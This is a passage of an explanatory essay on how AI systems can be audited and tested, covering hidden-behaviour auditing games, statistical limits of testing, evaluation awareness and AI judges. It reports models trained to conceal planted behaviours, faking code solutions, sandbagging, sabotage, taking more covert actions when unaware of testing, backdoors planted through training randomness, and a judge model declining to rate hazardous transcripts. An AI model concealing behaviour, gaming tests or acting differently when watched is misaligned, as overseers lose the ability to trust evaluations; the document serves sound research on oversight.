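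Developers are normally in the same position as the teams, because they don't know everything that training has instilled in a model. Marks's group knew the answer only because they had planted it. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one model, and with only four teams the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Researchers also can't repeat the exercise with the same people, who now know the answer.

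Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore had an AI investigator search 56 models. They had planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that displayed it. The rest learned it from documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way, with 40,000 documents for each behaviour. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour.

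The documents matter for the maker's knowledge argument because they only described the behaviour and never showed the model's side of a conversation. A developer who trained a model on millions of documents that no employee had read could presumably instil a behaviour the same way by accident.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, succeeding in up to 58.0% of runs, when a second AI model gave it many varied prompts for techniques such as raw text continuation. No tool that read or altered a model's internals did as well.

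Those tools belong to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into many patterns that people can often label. In models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it revealed patterns related to AI governance, and the investigator's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Supplying varied prompts raised the number to 15. In another case, the model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder revealed a good clue, patterns related to programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and didn't discover the faking.

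Across all the models, sparse autoencoders helped little. A tool that adjusted a model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because models often reported faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it identified 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The easiest group had learned the behaviours from documents and had weaker training against admitting them, while the hardest had learned from conversations and had stronger training. In the hardest group, the investigator did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is most like future frontier models.

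These numbers may understate what interpretability can do. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the investigator, not the tool, was responsible for the failure with the programming clue. Questioning a model from outside can also fail. In another auditing game from 2025, it was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

However, real hidden behaviours may be harder to find than planted ones. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a tendency that emerged over the whole of training could be spread more widely through the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with naturally occurring ones.

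Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a procedure closer to the one Anthropic uses. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models and picked out the three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, without accusing the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. The result is therefore reassuring about crude sabotage but is little evidence that an audit would catch concealed sabotage, which would worry a developer more.

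For now, interpretability mainly suggests hypotheses, which investigators then have to check by testing the model. It does provide real knowledge, but that knowledge is more like a biologist's knowledge of a cell than the knowledge Vico thought we have of a triangle because we construct it. Anyone with the weights can acquire it, whether or not they trained the model.

### Managing without full understanding

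Developers can fairly reply that they do not need to know how a system works to manage it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. London makes the same case for AI in medicine, using the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Engineers keep most bridges standing by loading sample beams until they break, building with a generous safety margin and inspecting for cracks.

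An agency that required complete understanding of its software would have to give up most of it. But anyone who defends AI systems on this ground is no longer arguing that developers understand them because they built them. Doctors trusted aspirin because it had worked for earlier patients, not because a chemist made it. A drug company knows the exact structure of the molecule it makes, but regulators still require trials because the structure alone doesn't show what the drug will do in the human body. Similarly, a developer can see all 70 billion of a model's weights and still need to test the model to learn how it will behave.

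The reply also implies that if confidence rests on a record of performance, a developer's assurance is only as good as the measurements behind it, which anyone with the same access could repeat. Similarly, an engineer who says a beam will hold can cite tests in which beams were loaded until they broke.

Not all engineering methods apply to AI decision systems. Engineers can build a safety margin into a beam because they can calculate how much more load a thicker beam of the same steel will carry. It is hard to say what "three times stronger than necessary" would mean for a fraud detector. Testing is also less dependable, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

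Developers learn much about a system by building it. If they kept records and have no reason to slant their answers, they can say where the data came from, who labelled it, what objective they used, and which versions they abandoned and why. An outsider might need months to reconstruct these facts, and could never recover some of them. The official therefore has good reason to ask the vendor which years' claims the system was trained on. But the vendor will know whether it works on this year's claims from her own town only if somebody has checked.

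## What testing can and cannot establish

Suppose the vendor ran the screening system on 1,000 of this year's claims from the official's town, and investigators checked each claim by hand and found that the system had got every one right. The official still has to decide what she can conclude from this about the next 100,000 claims.

Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years on the machines of the time. Any shorter test leaves cases untried, and the circuit may be wrong in one of them.

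Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove their programs correct instead of relying on tests. Most decisions about people can't be proved correct, so agencies have to rely on tests. Tests can't rule out failures, but they can put an upper limit on how often failures are likely to happen.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

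(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.003, so it might still fail 3,000 times in a million decisions. A system with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty.

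The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the failure rate, since a perfect system would produce the same clean record. Someone who applied the rule to many systems would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system's true rate is below 3 in 1,000. If the vendor had found one failure in the 1,000, the bound would have risen from 3 to about 4.7 in 1,000, so a single failure is weaker evidence against a system than people may think.

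The official also needs to know how many of the 1,000 test cases were honest claims and how many were fraudulent. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, about 980 were honest and 20 were fraudulent. For honest claims, the bound on wrong flags is about 0.3%, or 300 of the 98,000 honest claimants in the earlier example. With only 20 fraudulent claims tested, the exact formula gives a bound of 14% on missed fraud, so the system could still miss one fraud in seven. To learn more about missed fraud, the vendor would have to test many more fraudulent claims.

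### How far a car would have to drive

Road deaths are rare per mile driven, which makes them hard to test for. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They used the same formula in the form C = 1 − R^n, where R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence level.

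In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That standard would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

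These figures assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. It would take longer if the cars were safer, because deaths would be less frequent.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's model and others like it for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the bell curve. They did use it for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, but they expected 96 deaths over that distance, enough to make the approximation reasonable.

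In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), a message to a mailing list, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested a different way to reduce the distance, which was to count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and they will still do so when a computer is driving. On RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough to test the crash rate, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year. The argument is good as long as driverless cars have the same mixture of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided every scrape in a car park but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving fast would look much safer than it was.

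Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, so widespread deployment would be "the true test". The public would be part of that test.

### Waymo's record

This has since happened on a large scale. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly Kalra and Paddock's distance. Waymo itself publishes the mileage and a comparison with human drivers in the same cities.

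| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. They were in about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate, and that difference is too large to plausibly be due to luck.

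Waymo's record does not settle whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, in San Francisco in January 2025, when another driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the human death rate includes crashes where someone else was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this death too. Even a single death in 271.3 million miles puts the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the national human rate of 1.09. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

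Some cases are hard to classify. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). How one such case is classified matters little among 180 injury crashes, but it matters a great deal when the expected number of deaths is three.

Waymo has an interest in these results, although federal rules require it to report the crashes and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, describes a separate study of its own in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to TechSpot's summary, Waymo had 1.28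 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The insurers' study also found that Waymo's crash rate varied widely by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, and kept 22% of 736. They also depended on mileage data that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Cruise, a rival, had 50 reportable crashes in the same period, but IIHS could not calculate its crash rate without its mileage.

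Many of Waymo's crashes were not its fault. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist at Understanding AI read reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and was struck by how many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. That makes Waymo's record more impressive, though the comparison with human drivers already counts crashes regardless of fault.

These figures pool many versions of the software. As Waymo explains, dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each, but a passenger rides with only the latest version. That version's own record starts at zero when it is released, and the earlier miles are evidence about it only if the changes did not make it worse.

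### Software that must almost never fail

Some software would need far more testing than even Waymo's mileage provides. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure to be about as rare as one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and any important change to the software would mean starting the test again.

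Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued in 1993 that nobody could measure the reliability of such software by testing it. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But if just 1% of each program's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together once in a million, which is 100 times as often. Different programmers often find the same parts of a problem hard, and an experiment in the 1980s with 27 separately written programs had found that they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Checking that two programs fail independently means waiting for them to fail together, which takes about as long as testing the software's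 reliability directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record says about the future. If a person starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

If all we know about a system is that it has run without failure for some period, the chance that it will do so for another period of the same length is one half. So an official who has seen only that a system passed 1,000 tests without error should expect about an even chance of an error in the next 1,000 claims. Someone who has watched a flight computer run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it about one chance in a million of lasting a billion more.

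An engineer would object that nobody starts out so ignorant, because engineers know how they designed the system, which parts they have used before and what they have proved about it. Bishop's argument about seat belts uses prior knowledge in this way. Suppose engineers have studied a program closely enough to be 90% sure it has no serious fault. If it does have one, they expect it to fail once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that it has the fault is about 0.5%. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, they would have needed about 5,200 clean tests to be as confident, so studying the design saved them about 2,200 tests.

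Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but doubted that it could close a gap of this size. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers' reasoning contains a mistake and that, if it does, the flight computer fails once in a million hours. The average failure rate is then at least one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit, however good the design is otherwise. To claim a rate of one in a billion, the engineers must be almost certain of their reasoning as well as their program. Airliners with such software do fly safely, but people learned how safe it was mostly after the airliners entered service.

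Design evidence is also scarcer for learned systems, because nobody wrote the rule that a neural network follows. Waymo relies partly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. It has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging evidence about fatal crashes, whose rate Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to measure, but they come from the developer and depend on the simulation's accuracy.

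### Test cases and real cases

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. When the two differ, which is called distribution shift, the failure rate can rise even if the system stays the same. Suppose the benefit screener errs on 0.1% of claims from employees and 20% of claims from self-employed people, whose incomes are irregular. If 1% of the test claims come from self-employed people, the overall error rate is about 0.3%. In a town where they make 10% of the claims, it is about 2.1%, seven times as high. If the vendor left self-employed people out of the tests, 1,000 tests without an error would provide no evidence about the screener's accuracy on their claims.

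Waymo's benchmark covers city streets in places with little or no snow. It excludes motorways, where the company has driven few miles so far. Its figures can't show how Waymo's cars would do in a Minneapolis winter, but they provide some evidence about new places. When Waymo added airports and the city of Atlanta, it reported that its safety record had held up, and in Atlanta it measured 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. The evidence on serious injuries there is much thinner. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, which its website gives as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15% chance of having none.

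With language models, small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of system. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI when asked, using questions written by people. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. Testing one model 1,000 times with a single phrasing would therefore show mainly how it responds to that phrasing. The trials would also not be independent in the way the formula requires.

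The obvious remedy is to keep measuring on real cases after release, as the Swedish mammography trial did by running within ordinary screening. Such monitoring gets too little attention. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, cite a March 2026 report in which the standards agency NIST found that far more money and effort go into assessing AI before release than into monitoring it afterwards.

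### What a score measures

A test can use realistic cases and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. If the vendor had marked the system's 1,000 answers against old case files, for example, it would have measured only how often the system agreed with past investigators, including when they were wrong.

Developers of frontier AI often can't run the test they most want to run. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't have it try, so developers use proxy tasks instead, such as questions about laboratory procedures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise, a model could fail every proxy and still be dangerous because it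 found another route to the weapon. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, with enough expert help. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might approach a task in ways no person would.

Test scores also become less informative when people aim for them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and Gasser and colleagues apply it to AI. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included parts of several standard tests, and researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. A model trained on the questions may be reproducing the answers, so a higher score can reflect greater ability, familiarity with the test, or both.

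Even an uncontaminated score may be hard to interpret. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim asks whether 90% is excellent or merely good, and notes that comparisons with "human level" depend on whether the humans were experts or undergraduates and how long they had. But he thinks ignoring the scores would be worse, since even a bad evaluation gives some information to people who understand what it measured. Barnett and Thiergart would probably agree, because they also want the tests to continue. They oppose using the results to argue that a system is safe without publishing and defending the assumptions behind that argument. A vendor could reasonably publish and defend its assumptions about a fraud detector in a page or two.

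### Drawing out the best performance

An agency wants to know how well its screener does in ordinary use, so it should test the screener as its officials will use it. A test for dangerous abilities is meant to find out what a model can do at its best. If a model fails to break into a computer network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance.

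The rule of three applies here too, with a successful attack counting as the failure. If a model tries 1,000 times and never succeeds, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean record over 1,000 attempts therefore gives little assurance if attempts are easy to repeat and one success is enough.

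Barnett and Thiergart think testers can partly solve the problem when the concern is human misuse. Testers can use a version of the model without its safety training and train it further on the task, while the public gets only a monitored version. If the testers still fail with those advantages, an ordinary criminal probably will too. The argument is weaker if someone steals the model or its weights are public, because the attacker then has the same advantages and perhaps more time.

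Testing does not work when the worry is what the model might do by itself. Testers then need to know the limit of what the model can do, and they can't be sure they have reached it, because someone may find a better way to draw out its abilities next year. The model might also underperform on purpose. Developers also use tests to predict what the next model will be able to do. They plan to stop when they see early signs of a dangerous ability, which assumes that the signs appear well before the ability does. Barnett and Thiergart find no method that could establish how large this gap is, or whether there is one.

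### Systems that recognise a test

All this reasoning assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That is a safe assumption for a benefit screener, which computes the same score from the same form. It was false for Volkswagen's diesel cars. Gasser and colleagues recall that the company's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. American regulators learned of this in 2015. A frontier AI model may come to behave differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to.

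Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. The training programme MATS and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, studied this in 2025 by asking language models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, and that the best models did nearly as well as people. They also overestimated how often they were being tested. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed evaluation awareness during the company's own safety tests. Fortune (2025) reports that, in a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, the model replied that it thought it was being tested and would prefer the testers to be honest about it.

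According to *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, tests of a model's values require the model to act as it would in real deployment, which it may not do if it thinks the situation is fake. Recognising a test does no harm if the model's behaviour stays the same, but there is some evidence that it can change. In an experiment Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model took more covert actions when researchers removed passages from its written reasoning in which it noted that it was in a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The belief that it was in a test therefore affected its conduct, but only in part, and Hobbhahn says his team does not fully understand why.

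A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly raise the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 1,000 clean tests, only the 200 it took for real use are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it recognised every test, the results would provide no such evidence. The tendency to overestimate testing reduces bad behaviour in real use, because a model that often mistakes real users for testers will behave well with them too, but developers can't safely rely on that mistake lasting.

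A model's behaviour may also depend on who seems to be asking. In a study published for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave two of Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter of these were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The others were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

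The average effects were too consistent to be chance but too small to change the result of most tests. With the well-known AI people, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. They graded answers lower by 0.11 points out of 10.

The effects were larger for a few individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its predictions of its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. Another model, GLM-5.2, responded most strongly to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th.

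Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these changes, and they mostly measured what models say about themselves, which may differ from what the models do. But most safety tests use made-up names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed the effect. In the main experiment, the models mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user far more often, in one case 64% of the time. The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never did, but their behaviour still shifted.

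Researchers disagree about what to do. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo says that testers should find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that reading samples of real use does not let people anticipate problems before they happen. How much this limitation matters depends on how far the harm can be undone. An agency that finds a wrongly stopped payment in last week's sample can usually restore the money, though the family may already have missed a rent payment. If a model has helped someone break into a hospital's network, finding the conversation a week later is much less useful.

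## Using AI systems to assess AI systems

Judging a system's output requires reading it, and there is often too much for people to read. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to look for bugs in proposed changes to software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. At ten minutes per change, the same work would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days.

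People are also sometimes responsible for work that is too hard for them to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that AI systems may eventually defend the safety of their successors with arguments that no human can follow. The usual proposal is to have AI systems help assess such work, on the grounds that checking work is often easier than producing it.

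### When checking is easier

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's research plans, gives the example of peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers therefore beat chance by only 14.5 percentage points, but they did so in about 1% of the time it took to write the papers.

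Checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks but not for others. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a finished sudoku takes moments to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make checking easier.

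What the checker has to establish also matters. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about overseeing language models, the speaker notes that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. But a person who approves a program needs to know that no serious bugs remain, and a review that reports no bugs is weaker evidence of that. Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. This was probably the right choice for a tool that programmers use every day, but it makes a clean review less reassuring.

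Checking is hardest when the producer is trying to deceive the checker. The essay on OpenAI's approach concedes this. It describes how a malicious system could plant a back door in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, a trick that a reviewer would miss if they had never heard of it.

AI can help people check AI systems, but how much it helps is uncertain. The same essay cites an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had much less success in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception, then used each side's confidence to choose between the human and model answers. The chosen answers were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. On 8.9%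 of questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at catching its mistakes. The participants came from an online recruitment service, and experts might have done better.

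How much an AI assistant helps people also depends on what it shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. People did better when it showed only the search results and evidence.

### Judges and automated auditors

In many assessments, a language model gives the verdict itself. For example, the benefits agency might use one to check 10,000 letters that another model has written to claimants.

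1. Someone writes the criteria, such as "the letter gives the reason for the decision", and a scale from 1 to 5.
2. A program sends the judge, which is a language model, the criteria, the claimant's file and one letter, and asks for a single digit.
3. The program records the digit, or the probability the judge assigns to each digit. If the judge gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4.
4. People score a random sample of the same letters, and the agency compares their scores with the judge's.

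The agency should be wary of letting a model write the criteria. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models are better at judging a given answer than at listing every acceptable one, and they leave items out without indicating that the list is incomplete.

An automated auditor also creates the situations to be judged. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model, the auditor, receives an instruction about what to investigate. It invents a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. A judge then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

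Invented scenarios can contain inconsistencies that let the target system recognize that it is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore starts each audit from a real, harmless coding session. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that audit results can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

AI assessors sometimes refuse to rate what they are given. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers asked two models to rate how auditors had behaved in 893 transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about hacking or about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. An assessment that relied on Claude Opus 5 alone would have had gaps where the possible harm was greatest.

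### Agreement with people

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading. If each of them passes 95% of letters at random, they will agree on 90.5%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the person agreed on 96% of the letters, kappa would be 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

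The choice of rating scale can change how closely an AI judge appears to agree with experts. In *RECITE* (2026), experts and GPT-4o judged revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, with partial credit for near misses, the model's kappa with the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 among the experts themselves. On a yes-or-no scale, the model's kappa with the experts was only 0.29.

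*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that a hand check confirmed 261 of 272 automated verdicts, or 96%. However, the checkers compared each item with the recorded verdict, and people who know a machine's answer tend to accept it. Scoring the items without seeing the verdicts would have been a harder test.

The choice of human raters makes an even larger difference. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five online workers had rated separately. One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the workers'. Each worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the other workers', so they were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the workers' no better than the judge's scores did. A vendor could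 truthfully report either 0.55 or 0.04 as agreement with humans. It would make sense to ask some claimants about the agency's letters, since officials may find a letter clear when claimants do not.

### Favouritism and shared mistakes

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several of the many biases researchers have found in AI judges, including favouring an answer because of its position or length. Judges also tend to prefer their own answers. That could be fair if their answers were better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each medical judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

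Using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a key, the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

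Such resemblance is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. The questions must explain part of this agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and an error in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong in the same way. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

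An AI judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and reject a right answer if its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. More generally, if each misses a share m and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

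m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches 45% of the faults that got past the first. It may still be worth using, but someone who assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%. The same calculation applies when one model writes an answer and another marks it. If each is wrong on 10% of questions, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are wrong on 5.5%, and the marker will pass many of those answers.

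Engineers met this problem long before language models. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write the same program separately. It had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

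Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If each program had failed just as often but independently of the others, this would have happened about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these cases. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, though the most experienced of them also made mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson concluded that writing several versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

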